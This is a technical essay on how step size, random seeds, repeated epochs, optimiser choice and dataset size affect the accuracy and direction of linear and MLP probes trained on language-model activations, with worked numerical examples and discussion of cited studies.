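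Smaller steps also take longer to reach w*. With λ = 1, removing 99% of the initial error takes about 44 steps at η = 0.1 and 458 at η = 0.01. The same factor, 1 − ηλ, determines how correlated the errors at nearby checkpoints are. In the running example, an epoch has 24 steps, so the correlation between checkpoints one epoch apart is 0.9²⁴ = 0.08 with the larger step size and 0.99²⁴ = 0.79 with the smaller one. This makes the accuracy curve jagged when steps are large. When they are small, the curve drifts, and a rise lasting several epochs can look like progress even though the weight is only fluctuating around w*.

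The formula relies on several assumptions:

- The step size and curvature are constant, and ηλ is between 0 and 2. Above 2, each step overshoots by more than the error it was meant to correct. For a probe with many weights, *Mini-Batch Covariance, Diffusion Limits, and Oracle Complexity in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026) gives the corresponding limit as η < 2/λmax, where λmax is the largest curvature in any direction.
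- The noise has a constant variance and is independent from step to step. It doesn't have to follow a normal distribution, as *Noise and Fluctuation of Finite Learning Rate Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2020) points out. But most training code shuffles the data and uses every example once per epoch, so the deviations of the batches partly cancel by the end of the epoch. The formula then tends to overstate the jitter between end-of-epoch checkpoints.
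- Training has lasted long enough for the variance to settle. In directions with almost no curvature this may never happen, and *Why SGD is not Brownian Motion* (2026) finds that the variance there keeps growing roughly in proportion to the number of steps.
- A finite best value exists. Without weight decay, linearly separable data have none, because larger weights always lower the loss a little more. The noise also fades in that case, since every error p − y shrinks towards zero.

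Under these assumptions, the weight is still correct on average, as *Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2024) shows for constant step sizes. Averaging the weights from many late checkpoints would therefore remove much of the jitter.

The jitter can move accuracy a lot while raising the loss very little. *Exact information accounting for SGD methods* (2026) derives the average excess loss as half the curvature times the variance. In the example, this is 0.0026 at the larger step size, too small to notice on most loss curves.

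### When scores crowd the threshold

The offset b fluctuates like any other weight. For example, raising it by 0.073 adds 0.073 to every score without affecting AUROC. Accuracy changes only if some statements had scores between −0.073 and 0, because only those statements switch from "false" to "true".

The table compares two sets of 600 test statements, each half true and half false, with normally distributed scores. The crowded set's scores are the spread-out set's scores divided by 20.

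| Test set | Mean score, true and false | Standard deviation in each class | AUROC | Accuracy before the shift | Accuracy after the shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread out | +1 and −1 | 1 | 0.92 | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| Crowded | +0.05 and −0.05 | 0.05 | 0.92 | 84.1% | 65.8% |

In the crowded set, the probe now labels as "true" about 156 false statements that it had classified correctly, and it correctly classifies about 46 true statements that it had missed. The net loss is 110 correct answers, or 18 points of accuracy. The offset may drift back in the next epoch and restore them. AUROC would stay flat throughout.

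A change in the weights w can have the same effect. Activations often share a large component, and a small change in w along that component adds nearly the same amount to every score. Subtracting the mean training activation from every activation prevents this only for test data with about the same mean.

Khatri's main experiment shows a different pattern, in which flips near the threshold almost cancel. The experiment kept the trained probes fixed and changed how the language model ran, either by processing 4, 8 or 16 texts at a time or by storing numbers at a different precision. Either change alters the rounding of the activations. When a probe read the last token of the prompt, only 0.076% of its answers differed between two such runs. When it read the twentieth generated token, 2.76% differed, mostly because rounding had led the model to write different text. In total, 6,671 answers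 flipped from the first class to the second and 6,813 flipped the other way. Accuracy therefore moved by only 0.31 points on average, and AUROC moved by 0.05 points.

Shifting the offset flips answers in only one direction, so accuracy can jump even though the ranking stays the same. When flips balance out, accuracy barely moves even though many individual answers change. Khatri found that accuracy understated the share of changed answers by a factor of two to nine.

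### What the seed leaves in the weights

Step noise disappears if every batch contains all the training data, but linear probes with different seeds can still end up with different weights. The gradient-descent update for w is a sum of training activations, each multiplied by a number. However many steps the run takes, the final weights are therefore

w = w₀ + c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + … + cₙxₙ

where w₀ is the random starting point and the c's are numbers that training determines. Training can change w only within the span of the training activations, meaning the set of all vectors that such sums can produce. The part of w₀ at right angles to the span stays exactly as the seed set it.

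For example, suppose activations have two numbers, and every true training statement has the activation (1, 0) and every false one (−1, 0). The second number is always zero, so the gradient for the second weight is zero and that weight keeps its starting value. One seed starts it at 0.3 and another at −0.3, and training brings the first weight to 0.5 in both runs, with an offset of zero. The two probes then give identical scores to all the training statements. But a new true statement with the activation (1, 2) scores 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1 with the first seed and 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1 with the second, so the second probe wrongly classifies it as false.

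In the running example, 2,400 activations span at most 2,400 of the 5,120 dimensions, so training leaves the initial weights unchanged in at least 2,720 dimensions. The effect of these leftover weights depends on their size and on the new activations. PyTorch, a common software library for training networks, by default draws each weight of a linear layer uniformly between −1/√d and 1/√d, where d is the number of inputs. Suppose the squares of an activation's numbers average 1, and a share f of its squared length lies outside the span. The seed then adds a random amount to the score with a standard deviation of √(f/3), which is 0.06 for f = 1% and 0.32 for f = 30%. Held-out statements from the same template probably have a small f, while other kinds of text may have a larger one. Variation of either size can change the classification of statements near the threshold, but is too small to matter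 for a statement with a score of 5.

The seed also has some influence inside the span. Each step of gradient descent multiplies the remaining error in each direction by 1 − ηλ, so the probe's weights change very slowly in directions where the training activations hardly vary. With λ = 0.0001 and η = 0.1, 99% of the initial error remains after 1,000 steps.

Weight decay, which multiplies all the weights by a number slightly below 1 at every step, eventually removes the untrained part, but this can take a very long time. Kramár and colleagues used a step size of 0.0001 and a weight decay of 0.003, which together shrink the weights by 0.00003% per step. At that rate, decay alone removes 0.03% of the initial weights over their 1,000 steps, and would take about 2.3 million steps to remove half. With plain gradient descent, starting all the weights at zero avoids the problem, because there is no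 random part to remove.

The argument also fails for Adam, the optimiser in most of the probe studies discussed here, because Adam divides each weight's step by the typical size of that weight's recent gradients. Suppose all the training activations are multiples of (3, 1). The gradients are then multiples of (3, 1) too, and plain gradient descent moves w only along that line. Adam rescales the two coordinates to the same size and moves w along (1, 1), which is partly outside the span. Adam therefore changes the part of w that plain gradient descent doesn't, but the training data can't show whether this is an improvement. The seed also still contributes, because a weight whose input is zero in every training activation keeps its starting value.

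### Linear and nonlinear probes

With weight decay, linear probes trained from different seeds move towards the same solution, so the remaining differences come from step noise and unfinished training. More steps and a smaller step size reduce both, and an exact solver makes them negligible. For example, *Large Reported CHB-MIT Adaptation Gains Disappear with Pretrained Encoders and Matched Probes* (2026) fitted 840 linear probes until the gradient was almost zero.

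Training can lead an MLP probe to many different solutions, and further training doesn't make them the same. Some differ only in the order of their hidden units and give identical answers. Others combine the activation's values differently and give different answers on new data. Kramár and colleagues trained on the full batch, so their runs had no batch noise, yet the test loss of some nonlinear designs still varied widely between seeds.

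Such a spread can persist when a whole network is trained. Picard (2021), in *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, trained a nine-layer image network from 500 seeds. Average accuracy stopped rising after about 25 epochs, but the spread between seeds didn't narrow from then on, and the final accuracies ran from 90.14% to 91.41%. This shows only that the runs give different answers, which isn't enough to support Picard's inference that some seeds are intrinsically better than others. In Jordan's long CIFAR-10 runs, described above, seeds that did well on one set of images had almost no advantage on others.

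Runs can also have the same accuracy and still give different answers. Two probes with 90% accuracy, for example, can disagree on anything from 0% to 20% of the statements. *Measuring the Instability of Fine-Tuning* (Du and Nguyen, 2023) gives the extreme case of two classifiers that are each right on the half of the data where the other is wrong. Both score 50%, so the standard deviation of their accuracy is zero, but they disagree on every example. For fine-tuned language models, the paper recommends other measures alongside the standard deviation, such as pairwise disagreement, which is the share of examples on which two runs give different answers, averaged over all pairs of runs.

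### Measured spread between seeds

Guthrie, Oughton and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bench CLS*, measured the spread between seeds with linear probes on networks that process satellite images. The probes distinguish ten kinds of site, including airports, solar farms and data centres. The three seeds changed the initial weights and the order of the data, but not the training or test images. Each probe trained for 25 epochs with AdamW (Adam with weight decay), a step size of 0.001 and batches of 16. Guthrie and colleagues plotted the mean validation score across seeds after every epoch, with a band of one standard deviation, and tested the checkpoint with the best validation score.

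The main measure was macro F1. For each class, F1 combines the share of the class's images that the probe finds with the share of the probe's predictions for that class that are right. Macro F1 is the average of these scores over the classes. The table gives the mean and standard deviation over the three seeds for five of the seven pretrained models and an untrained network.

| Network | Accuracy (%) | Macro F1 |
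|---|---|---|
| AlphaEarth Foundations | 27.5 ± 0.1 | 0.266 ± 0.001 |
| Prithvi-EO-2.0 | 33.1 ± 1.1 | 0.301 ± 0.001 |
| DINOv3 | 40.3 ± 1.1 | 0.376 ± 0.002 |
| CROMA | 30.9 ± 2.8 | 0.291 ± 0.010 |
| SatlasPretrain S1 | 29.0 ± 2.7 | 0.210 ± 0.023 |
| Untrained ResNet-18 | 23.1 ± 0.9 | 0.130 ± 0.005 |

Scores for individual classes may vary even when their average is steady. The probes on Prithvi had a standard deviation of 0.001 in macro F1, but 0.053 for power plants and 0.043 for one kind of electrical substation. Some classes gained when others lost, so these changes offset each other in the average.

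Guthrie and colleagues attribute the variation to rare classes and random initial weights rather than to the particular network, noting that the untrained network's spread falls within the range of the others. But every probe in the comparison had the same rare classes and the same kind of random start, so standard deviations from 0.001 to 0.023 suggest that the activations matter too. With only three seeds, the true standard deviation could plausibly be anything from half to six times the measured one if scores are normally distributed, but even that would not make the two extremes equal.

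The part of the weights that plain gradient descent can't change probably explains little of this spread. The probes had about 13,000 training images and at most 1,024 numbers per activation, so the training activations could span the whole space. Step noise, slow directions and the choice of checkpoint are more plausible causes. AlphaEarth had the smallest spread in accuracy and also has the shortest activations, with 64 numbers each.

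Probe accuracy can vary more between seeds when there is very little training data. In *Encoded but Not Decoded*, Lu, Wang and Huang (2026) trained linear probes on 48 sentences to identify who is to perform an action, as in "John promised Mary to leave", where John is the one leaving. They used Adam without weight decay and reported the best accuracy across layers and token positions. Over three seeds, the standard deviation of this best accuracy ranged from zero to 6.4 points, or about three of the 48 sentences, depending on the language model. For the model with the largest deviation, the main results give 60.4% from a single seed, but the average over the three seeds was 56.9%. In *A Survey on Stability of Learning with Limited Labelled Data*, Pecher, Srba and Bielikova (2024) reviewed 415 papers, mostly about fine-tuning and prompting, and also concluded that randomness matters most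 when labels are few. They warn that changing only the seed can change how methods rank in a comparison.

Probe accuracy also tends to vary more between seeds on data unlike the training data. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), the standard deviation of probe AUROC over three seeds was below 0.02 for 10 of 11 language models, but about 0.20 for two models when the probe was applied to another dataset. Those seeds also changed the data splits. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) trained Azaria and Mitchell's MLP probe with five seeds and scored how well it ranked a model's answers by reliability. On one set of science questions, the score had a standard deviation of 0.10 when the probe's training data came from a different task. Averaging the score over three datasets reduced the standard deviation to 0.05, close to the 0.06 expected if the seed's effect on each dataset were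 independent.

These studies vary the seed but not the step size or the batch size, so they don't test the formula for step noise. *A General Multimodal Probing Framework for Data Fusion and Prediction* (2026) reports nine linear probes trained on the same split of hospital records, one for each combination of three step sizes and three seeds. This design can separate two of the causes, but a direct test of the formula would also require varying the batch size and saving many late checkpoints from each run.

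### Differences between training samples

Even a probe solved exactly, with no random choices, depends on which examples the researcher collected. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* measured this for 150 linear probes, covering 25 tasks, three layers and two language models. Each probe was trained five times, with a different fifth of the questions left out each time, so any two versions shared about three quarters of their training questions. The paper then compared the two versions of each probe whose weight vectors were least alike. The median cosine between them was 0.82 for one language model and 0.84 for the other, so the vectors were typically 33 to 35 degrees apart.

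The difference between the class means was much steadier, with a median cosine of 0.99, or an angle of about 8 degrees. A trained probe can weight some numbers in the activation solely because they cancel noise in the informative ones. This requires estimating how the noise in different numbers is related, which generally takes more data than estimating two averages.

Two weight vectors 35 degrees apart can classify nearly all the held-out statements alike if they differ mainly in directions where the statements' activations hardly vary. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) makes a similar point about its own probes, which have 2,049 adjustable numbers and only 64 training examples. Many boundaries separate so few points, so accuracy may be reliable even if the probe direction is not. Because the paper compares the directions of different probes, it checks separately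 whether they are stable. It retrains each probe 200 times, each time on 32 pairs drawn at random from the original 32, with repeats allowed. It counts a direction as stable if the new directions have an average cosine above 0.8 with the original. Each draw contains about 20 different pairs on average, so the check shows how far the direction moves when the probe loses about a third of its data.

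## Repeated epochs on a small dataset

Another epoch on the same data gives the probe no new statements to learn from. In the running example, the probe takes 1,200 gradient steps over 50 epochs, but it trains on the same 2,400 distinct statements in every epoch, so each statement is used in 50 of those steps.

During the first epoch, the number of steps and the number of distinct examples rise together, so a gain in held-out accuracy could come from either. From the second epoch on, only the number of steps rises. Extra steps can still improve accuracy on new statements, because 24 steps are rarely enough for the probe to learn all it can from the 2,400 statements. They can also leave accuracy unchanged or lower it. The outcome depends partly on how the weights change once the probe fits every training label.

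### Where gradient descent takes the weights

By the counting rule, a linear probe can fit all 2,400 labels, so without weight decay the logistic loss has no minimum at any finite weights. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that gradient descent with a small constant step size makes the weights grow as

w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t)

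Here t is the number of steps, w(t) is the weight vector after t steps, and log is the natural logarithm. The vector ŵ is constant during training and is the shortest weight vector that gives every true training statement a score of at least +1 and every false one a score of at most −1. The remainder ρ(t) stays bounded for almost all datasets, meaning the exceptions have probability zero if the activations come from a continuous distribution. Even in the exceptions, ρ(t) grows no faster than log log t. The theorem holds from any starting point, but it requires linearly separable data and no weight decay.

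The direction of ŵ is the maximum-margin direction. The margin of a boundary that separates the training data is its distance from the nearest training example. If the smallest score on the correct side is 1, that distance is 1/‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the length of w, so the shortest such w has the largest margin. As t grows, ŵ log t becomes much larger than ρ(t), and the probe direction approaches the direction of ŵ. (The theorem treats the offset b as one more weight, on an input that always equals 1. The result therefore differs slightly from a standard support vector machine, which leaves b out of the length.)

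The logarithm comes from the exponential tail of the loss. When an example has a large score s on the correct side, its loss and the size of its error p − y are both about e^(−s). With one weight and one example whose activation is 1, each step adds about η e^(−w) to the weight. The steps shrink as the weight grows, so after t steps w ≈ log(ηt) and the loss is about 1/(ηt). With many examples, those with the smallest scores have by far the largest errors, so the examples closest to the boundary eventually determine its direction.

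A case with two weights shows how slowly this happens. First flip the sign of every false statement's activation, so that a positive score always means a correct answer. Suppose nine of ten training statements then have the activation (1, 0) and the tenth has (0, 1). Each weight must be at least 1 to give every statement a score of 1, so ŵ = (1, 1). If the weights start at zero, the steps are very small and the loss is the sum of e^(−s) over the statements, then

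w₁ = log(9t + 1) and w₂ = log(t + 1)

where t is now the number of steps times the step size.

| t | w₁ | w₂ | Training loss | Angle from the maximum-margin direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 | 0.7 | 1.4 | 28° |
| 100 | 6.8 | 4.6 | 0.02 | 11° |
| 10,000 | 11.4 | 9.2 | 0.0002 | 6° |
| 1,000,000 | 16.0 | 13.8 | 0.000002 | 4° |

The nine similar statements give the first weight a lead that settles at log 9 = 2.2. This lead, ρ, never disappears, but it becomes small compared with the weights. Between t = 100 and t = 10,000, the training loss falls to a hundredth of its value while the probe direction turns by about 5 degrees. During the next hundredfold fall in loss, the direction turns by about 2 degrees.

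Soudry and colleagues show that this contrast is general. The training loss falls as 1/t, while the distance between the probe direction and the maximum-margin direction shrinks only as 1/log t for almost all datasets. Halving the distance that remains after 1,000 steps takes about a million steps, because log 1,000,000 is twice log 1,000. In the running example, that means training for about 42,000 epochs instead of 42.

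The boundary's slow turn can still change how the probe classifies new statements. In the two-weight case, a new statement with the activation (−0.75, 1) has the score w₂ − 0.75w₁. This is negative until about t = 730 and positive afterwards, although the probe has classified all ten training statements correctly since the first step. The late change corrects a mistake if the new statement is true and introduces one if it is false. The theorem gives the boundary's limit, but it doesn't determine whether the probe will be more accurate on new statements there.

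The seed sets the initial weights, and the part of them that lies outside the span of the training activations stays in ρ(t) unchanged. Its share of the weight vector shrinks only as 1/log t, so longer training reduces its influence very slowly.

### Why validation loss can rise while error falls

The maximum-margin probe ŵ classifies every training statement correctly but usually misclassifies some validation statements. If ŵ gives one of these a score of size c on the wrong side, w(t) gives it a score of about c log t on the same side. The logistic loss on a badly misclassified statement is roughly the size of its score, so this loss also grows as log t. Lower losses on other statements can't offset this growth indefinitely, because no loss can fall below zero, so a single misclassified validation statement is enough to make the average validation loss grow without limit.

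For example, suppose a probe classifies 90% of the validation statements correctly, each with a score of 2 on the correct side, and misclassifies the other 10%, each with a score of 1 on the wrong side. Its average loss is 0.9 × 0.127 + 0.1 × 1.313 = 0.246. Many epochs later, all the scores are three times as large and the error rate has fallen to 9%. The average loss is now 0.91 × 0.002 + 0.09 × 3.049 = 0.277. The loss has risen even though the probe makes fewer mistakes, because the remaining mistakes have larger scores on the wrong side.

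Soudry and colleagues observed this pattern when they trained a whole convolutional network, rather than a probe, on CIFAR-10. The last column of the table gives the length of the final layer's weights.

| Epoch | Training loss | Training error | Validation loss | Validation error | Weight length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.1 | 4% | 0.52 | 12.4% | 13.6 |
| 100 | 0.03 | 1.2% | 0.55 | 10.4% | 16.5 |
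| 200 | 0.02 | 0.6% | 0.77 | 11.1% | 19.6 |
| 400 | 0.002 | 0.07% | 0.77 | 9.1% | 20.3 |
| 2,000 | 0.0001 | 0% | 1.01 | 8.92% | 25.9 |
| 4,000 | 0.00003 | 0% | 1.18 | 8.9% | 27.5 |

Validation loss more than doubled while validation error fell by 3.5 points. Stopping training when the validation loss began to rise would have produced a clearly worse classifier.

The table is weaker evidence that training helps after the network fits the training set. Most of the improvement came by epoch 400, when the network still made a few training errors. The remaining 3,600 epochs lowered the validation error by 0.2 percentage points. If the validation set was CIFAR-10's usual 10,000 test images, that is a net gain of 20 images, which would be significant under McNemar's test only if no more than 104 answers had changed. The theorem also doesn't strictly apply, because it assumes fixed inputs and the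 network's internal features changed during training. A probe on a frozen network does have fixed inputs.

### Adam can take the weights elsewhere

The theorem covers gradient descent, and Soudry and colleagues saw the same tendency with momentum and with small batches. However, when they ran Adam for two million epochs on a small two-dimensional dataset, it classified every training point correctly but did not reach the maximum-margin direction.

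*The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* (2024) proves that, with step sizes that shrink suitably during training, Adam approaches a different maximum-margin direction than gradient descent does. Gradient descent finds the largest margin for weights of a given length, while Adam finds the largest margin for a given limit on the size of the largest weight. For a training activation of (3, 1), gradient descent's direction is (3, 1) itself. Adam's is (1, 1), 27 degrees away, because raising the smaller weight to the limit increases the score.

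That proof leaves out ε, a small constant that Adam adds to the typical gradient size before dividing by the sum. Fan and Szepesvári (2026), in *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification*, studied its effect when every batch contains all the data. While gradients are large compared with ε, Adam moves most weights at similar speeds. Once the training loss is so low that gradients are much smaller than ε, Adam divides them all by nearly the same number, so its steps resemble gradient descent's. The probe therefore approaches Adam's own maximum-margin direction first and turns towards the ordinary one much later.

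The delay depends on the step sizes. If they shrink as 1/√t, the steps begin to behave differently after a time proportional to (log 1/ε)², which is about 340 for PyTorch's default ε of 10⁻⁸. Reaching a fixed ordinary margin larger than Adam's own direction provides takes a time that grows as a power of 1/ε, and 1/ε is 100 million. These figures leave out constants that depend on the data, but they suggest that many training runs would end long before the second turn. Fan and Szepesvári find that the late change can improve or worsen accuracy on new data, depending on the data distribution.

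Batch size can also affect the direction a probe learns. In experiments on normally distributed data, *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) found that Adam with one example per batch ended closer to the ordinary maximum-margin direction than full-batch Adam did. Two probes trained with Adam on the same activations until the loss is almost zero could therefore differ if they used different batch sizes.

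### Three ways to misread the curves

Training loss can keep falling after the probe has stopped learning about truth. In the running example, the loss would fall towards zero even with random labels, because those are separable too. Once the probe fits every label, much of the fall comes from the growing length of w, which changes no classifications if b grows in proportion. A researcher can check this by saving the weights after each epoch. If the cosine between the directions at two checkpoints is close to 1 and none of the 600 held-out answers has changed, the extra epochs have mostly made the probe more confident.

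For the same reason, rising validation loss is weak evidence that the classifier has become worse. To separate confidence from quality, the researcher can divide all of a checkpoint's scores by the single number that minimizes its validation loss. In the numerical example above, dividing the later scores by 3 lowers the loss from 0.277 to 0.234, which is below the earlier 0.246, so the later probe is better once its scores are back on the old scale. If the loss still rises after the best rescaling, the scores have become less informative. Soudry and colleagues recommend watching validation error instead of validation loss when deciding whether to stop training. But the rise in loss still matters to anyone who uses the probe's output as a probability, because the probe has become overconfident.

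Rising validation accuracy is more convincing, but it can mislead when validation items share entities or templates with training items. Suppose half of the validation statements are about cities that also appear in the training set. Over 50 epochs, the probe memorises those cities, and its accuracy rises from 88% to 96% on that half but stays at 88% on the other. Overall accuracy climbs from 88% to 92%, although the probe has become no better at judging statements about new cities. Plotting the two halves separately shows where the gain comes from. The researcher has to write validation statements with different wording to check whether shared templates also inflate accuracy.

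### When more steps hurt and when they help

The main argument against long training is that it can fit noise in the labels. *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) analyses logistic regression with partly random labels and at least as many effective dimensions as examples. The training data are then separable even though the population isn't, so gradient descent eventually fits the noise along with the signal.

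Wu and colleagues proved that if training stops at a well-chosen point, the loss on new data, the error rate and the predicted probabilities all approach the best possible as the dataset grows. If training continues to convergence, the loss on new data is unbounded and the probabilities stay wrong by a constant amount. For a broad class of problems, a classifier that fits every training label also needs exponentially many examples to get close to the best possible error rate, while one stopped early needs only polynomially many. In a simulation with 1,000 examples in 2,000 dimensions, both loss and error on new data were low at a suitable stopping point and rose once the classifier fitted the whole training set. The labels in this simulation were so noisy that even the true weights would misclassify about 29% of new examples.

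These results are relevant even to statements about cities, whose labels are all correct, because a correct label can still be impossible to predict from the activation. If a language model never learned where a small town is, its activations for a true and a false statement about that town may not differ in any way related to truth. The label is then effectively random given the activation. Fitting it requires a weight pattern that happens to pick out that statement, and the same pattern adds noise to the scores of other statements.

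*A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* found a similar result with real probes. It trained linear regression probes to predict how reliable a language model's answers were, using 1,800 examples, which was fewer than the number of weights. It scored them with the prediction-rejection ratio (PRR), which is 1 if a probe ranks answers as well as possible by reliability and 0 if it does no better than chance. Probes trained by gradient descent scored 0.52 on data like their training data and 0.26 on a different task. Probes computed with the exact least-squares formula scored 0.39 and 0.05. Ridge regression, which penalises large weights as weight decay does, raised the exact solution's scores to 0.44 and 0.11. A likely explanation is that gradient descent stopped before it had fitted the noise, but the comparison didn't vary the number of steps, so it can't confirm this.

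Stopping early and penalising large weights are related. Wu and colleagues compared the solutions along gradient descent's path with those given by penalties of varying strength. For smooth convex problems such as logistic regression, the solutions can be paired so that the directions in each pair differ by at most 45 degrees. This guarantee is loose, so a researcher can't assume the two methods give the same probe. The stopping point in the proofs also depends on the true weights, which are unknown in practice, so researchers have to choose it with a validation set instead.

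Many directions fit the training labels, and some of them do badly on new data. Repeating epochs can help by bringing the probe closer to the direction with the largest margin. Vardi (2022), in *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms*, explains that gradient descent moves toward this direction, and that standard theorems guarantee good accuracy on new data from the same source when the margin is large enough. If training stops too soon, the probe may also barely use directions in which activations vary little, even if those directions carry information. Kramár and colleagues found at most mild overfitting even in probes they trained for 1,000 epochs.

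But this argument doesn't justify training for as long as possible. Vardi reports a result by Ohad Shamir that gradient descent has a sufficiently large margin on enough of the data long before it converges. A researcher who wants the maximum margin can also approach it much faster by changing the step size than by adding epochs. *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Nacson, Lee and colleagues, 2019) increases the step size as the gradient shrinks. For the exponential loss, the gap to the maximum margin then shrinks as log t/√t instead of 1/log t. Ignoring constants, these rates give 0.014 and 0.072 after a million steps.

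The two sides mostly disagree about how noisy the labels are, and the accuracy curves can give a researcher some idea of the noise. If a probe reaches 100% on the training statements and 99% on held-out ones, there is little noise to fit, and extra epochs are unlikely to do much harm or good. If training accuracy is still 100% but held-out accuracy is only 80%, the probe has probably fitted many labels that the activations don't explain. Extra epochs are then much riskier, and an earlier checkpoint or stronger weight decay is worth trying.

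### Steps and examples in BERT fine-tuning

An older experiment separated the effect of training steps from that of distinct examples, although it fine-tuned a whole language model instead of training probes. By 2020, many researchers had noticed that fine-tuning the large version of BERT on a small dataset gave very different results across seeds, and blamed the shortage of data. In *On the Stability of Fine-Tuning BERT*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow (2020) drew 1,000 training examples from each of three language datasets and fine-tuned BERT on each sample with 25 seeds. They compared training for three epochs with training for as many steps as fine-tuning on the full dataset would take.

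Many more runs failed when the networks were trained on 1,000 examples for three epochs (about 190 steps at a batch size of 16) than when they were trained on the full datasets. A failed run ended with an accuracy no higher than that of always guessing the most common label. Training on the 1,000 examples for as many steps as on the full datasets restored almost all of the original stability, with no failed runs on two of the datasets and only one on the third. However, these networks scored lower on the validation data for all three tasks than those trained on the full datasets.

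The first half of this finding doesn't apply directly to linear probes. Mosbach and colleagues traced the failed runs to gradients that almost vanished in BERT's lower layers early in training. A linear probe has no lower layers, so it can't fail in this way. Its training can still stop too soon, and a shorter run may also change how the step size rises and falls. The experiment's design is useful for probes because it varies the number of examples and the number of steps independently.

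### Plotting accuracy against distinct examples

To find out whether a probe needs more data or more training, a researcher can train it on subsets of different sizes for the same number of steps. Keeping the number of epochs the same doesn't separate the two effects, because a larger subset then also gets more steps. With batches of 100, the two designs compare as follows:

| Distinct statements | Epochs needed for 1,200 steps | Steps taken in 50 epochs |
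|---|---|---|
| 300 | 400 | 150 |
| 600 | 200 | 300 |
| 1,200 | 100 | 600 |
| 2,400 | 50 | 1,200 |

When every probe trains for 50 epochs, a probe with more statements also takes more steps, so either could cause accuracy to rise down the table. Training every probe for 1,200 steps keeps the amount of training constant, so the curve shows the effect of the additional statements.

All the probes need the same test set and step-size schedule. Each subset should include every statement about the cities it covers, since a second statement about a city already in the training set adds less than a statement about a new one. Each subset size needs several random subsets and seeds, especially the smallest, where one unusual sample can change accuracy a lot. The horizontal axis works best on a logarithmic scale, so that each doubling of the data takes up the same width.

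A fixed number of steps can still favour one dataset size over another. For example, 1,200 steps may be too few for 2,400 statements but enough to fit the noise in 300 statements. The researcher can therefore repeat the experiment at 300, 1,200 and 4,800 steps. Comparing step counts for the same subset shows the effect of longer training, and comparing subsets at the same step count shows the effect of more data. If accuracy levels off at 85% with 300 statements however long training lasts, but reaches 91% with 1,200, more epochs on the smaller subset will not close the gap.

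*A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* tests how dataset size affects Azaria and Mitchell's MLP probe. Most of the paper's experiments use 1,800 training examples, but an appendix reports results with two and four times as many. The table gives the average PRR over three question-answering datasets for probes on Llama 3.1 8B. The training data came from the test dataset itself, a mixture of other datasets, or a different task.

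| Layer | Training examples | Same dataset | Other datasets | Different task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle | 1,800 | 0.59 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| Middle | 3,600 | 0.59 | 0.37 | 0.17 |
| Middle | 7,200 | 0.62 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| Last | 1,800 | 0.51 | 0.17 | −0.10 |
| Last | 3,600 | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Last | 7,200 | 0.56 | 0.22 | 0.09 |

Training on four times the data raised scores on the same dataset slightly, by 0.03 for the middle layer and 0.05 for the last. Scores in the other columns move up and down, and much of this could be variation between seeds. Over five seeds, the middle-layer probe trained on 1,800 examples averaged 0.22 on the different task, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The 0.30 in the table came from a single favourable seed, so the fall to 0.17 is probably mostly luck. On the same dataset, the standard deviation was only 0.01, which makes the gain from 0.59 to 0.62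 more credible.

The choice of layer mattered more than the amount of data. With 1,800 examples, the middle-layer probe scored higher in every column than the last-layer probe with 7,200. The paper also tested a probe that Obeso and colleagues had trained on 10,000 examples, which scored 0.38 on short answers, compared with 0.46 for the middle-layer MLP probe trained on 1,800 examples from a mixture of other datasets. The two probes also differed in their labels and in whether training changed the language model, so the comparison is only weak evidence about dataset size.

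The appendix doesn't report the number of gradient steps. If the number of epochs stayed the same, the probes trained on four times the data also took four times as many steps, so the gain on the same dataset could come from the extra data or the extra steps. A simple control would be to train the probe on the original 1,800 examples for four times as many epochs and see whether its score also rises to 0.62.

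## Why out-of-distribution accuracy can move while in-distribution accuracy stays flat

A probe's direction keeps turning slightly throughout training, partly because the gradient steps are noisy and partly because the weights still drift after the probe fits every label. A small turn can leave accuracy almost unchanged on held-out statements of the kind the probe was trained on, yet change accuracy on another kind of statement by tens of percentage points.

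### A probe that reads two features

Suppose the activations in the running example contain just two informative numbers: a truth feature, which tracks whether the statement is true, and a match feature, which tracks whether the city and country in it belong together. In plain statements such as "The city of Sevastopol is in Ukraine", the features agree, and both average +2 for true statements and −2 for false ones. Each also has independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1.

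We can then test the probe on negated statements. "The city of Paris is not in Australia" is true because the city and country don't match, so the match feature averages −2 for true statements and +2 for false ones. The truth feature behaves as before. The match feature is spurious because its correlation with the label in the training data doesn't hold in general.

With the decision threshold at zero, only the probe direction matters. Let θ be its angle from the truth feature, so that the direction is (cos θ, sin θ). At 0° the probe reads only truth, and at 90° it reads only match. A true plain statement has an average score of 2 cos θ + 2 sin θ. Because the direction has length one, the noise in the score still has a standard deviation of 1. If Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z, then

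ID accuracy = Φ(2 cos θ + 2 sin θ)

OOD accuracy = Φ(2 cos θ − 2 sin θ)

| Angle θ | ID accuracy (plain statements) | OOD accuracy (negated statements) |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| 25° | 99.6% | 83% |
| 35° | 99.7% | 69% |
| 45° | 99.8% | 50% |
| 55° | 99.7% | 31% |
| 65° | 99.6% | 17% |

The two features are equally informative about plain statements, so ID accuracy is highest when the probe weights them equally, at 45°. The ID accuracy curve is level at its peak, so small turns barely change accuracy. Turning the probe by 10° lowers it by 0.03 points, or a fifth of one statement in a test set of 600. OOD accuracy peaks at a different angle and is falling fastest at 45°, by about 2 points per degree, so the same 10° turn changes it by 19 points.

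ID accuracy stays flat partly because it is so close to 100%, but it would stay nearly flat even if its peak were much lower. If the class means were ±0.5 instead of ±2, the best ID accuracy would be only 76%. A 10° turn from that peak would lower ID accuracy by 0.3 points and change OOD accuracy by 5 points.

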